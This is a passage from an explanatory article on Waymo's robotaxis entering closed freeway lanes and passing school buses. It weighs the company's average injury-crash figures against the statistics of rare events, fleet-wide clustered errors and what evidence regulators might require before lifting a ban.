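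Software fixes for such situations need their own testing. Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA is examining whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Average safety and rare situations

Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This is compatible with the DMV's finding, because the analysis covers injuries in all kinds of driving, while the DMV was concerned with what the cars do at a closure.

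Crashes in a rare situation barely change an average over so many miles. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is driven past a freeway closure, and the cars have injury crashes there 100 times as often as on other roads. Those miles would add only about 1 percent to the cars' injury crashes, and the reduction compared with human drivers would go from 82 to about 81.8 percent.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane events, so they wouldn't affect the figure even if it covered those months. This is weak evidence that entering a closure is safe. If the 11 entries were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24 percent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). The real uncertainty is greater because several of the cars entered on the same day.

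This clustering is a risk particular to fleets, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, as seven did on May 18. If one car enters a work zone, a crew may have time to get out of the way, but a second and third car soon afterwards are a greater danger. A fleet can pose this danger even if its average crash rate is low. Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, and without their rate we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do so more often.

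Measuring the cars' competency at closures, meaning the share of closures they recognize and handle correctly, would address the DMV's concern. Potter says the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. Neither the department nor Waymo has published a required success rate. If the standard were an entry rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, the cars would have to pass 299 independent closures without entering one. A hundred cars passing the same cones on one night would count as little more than one test.
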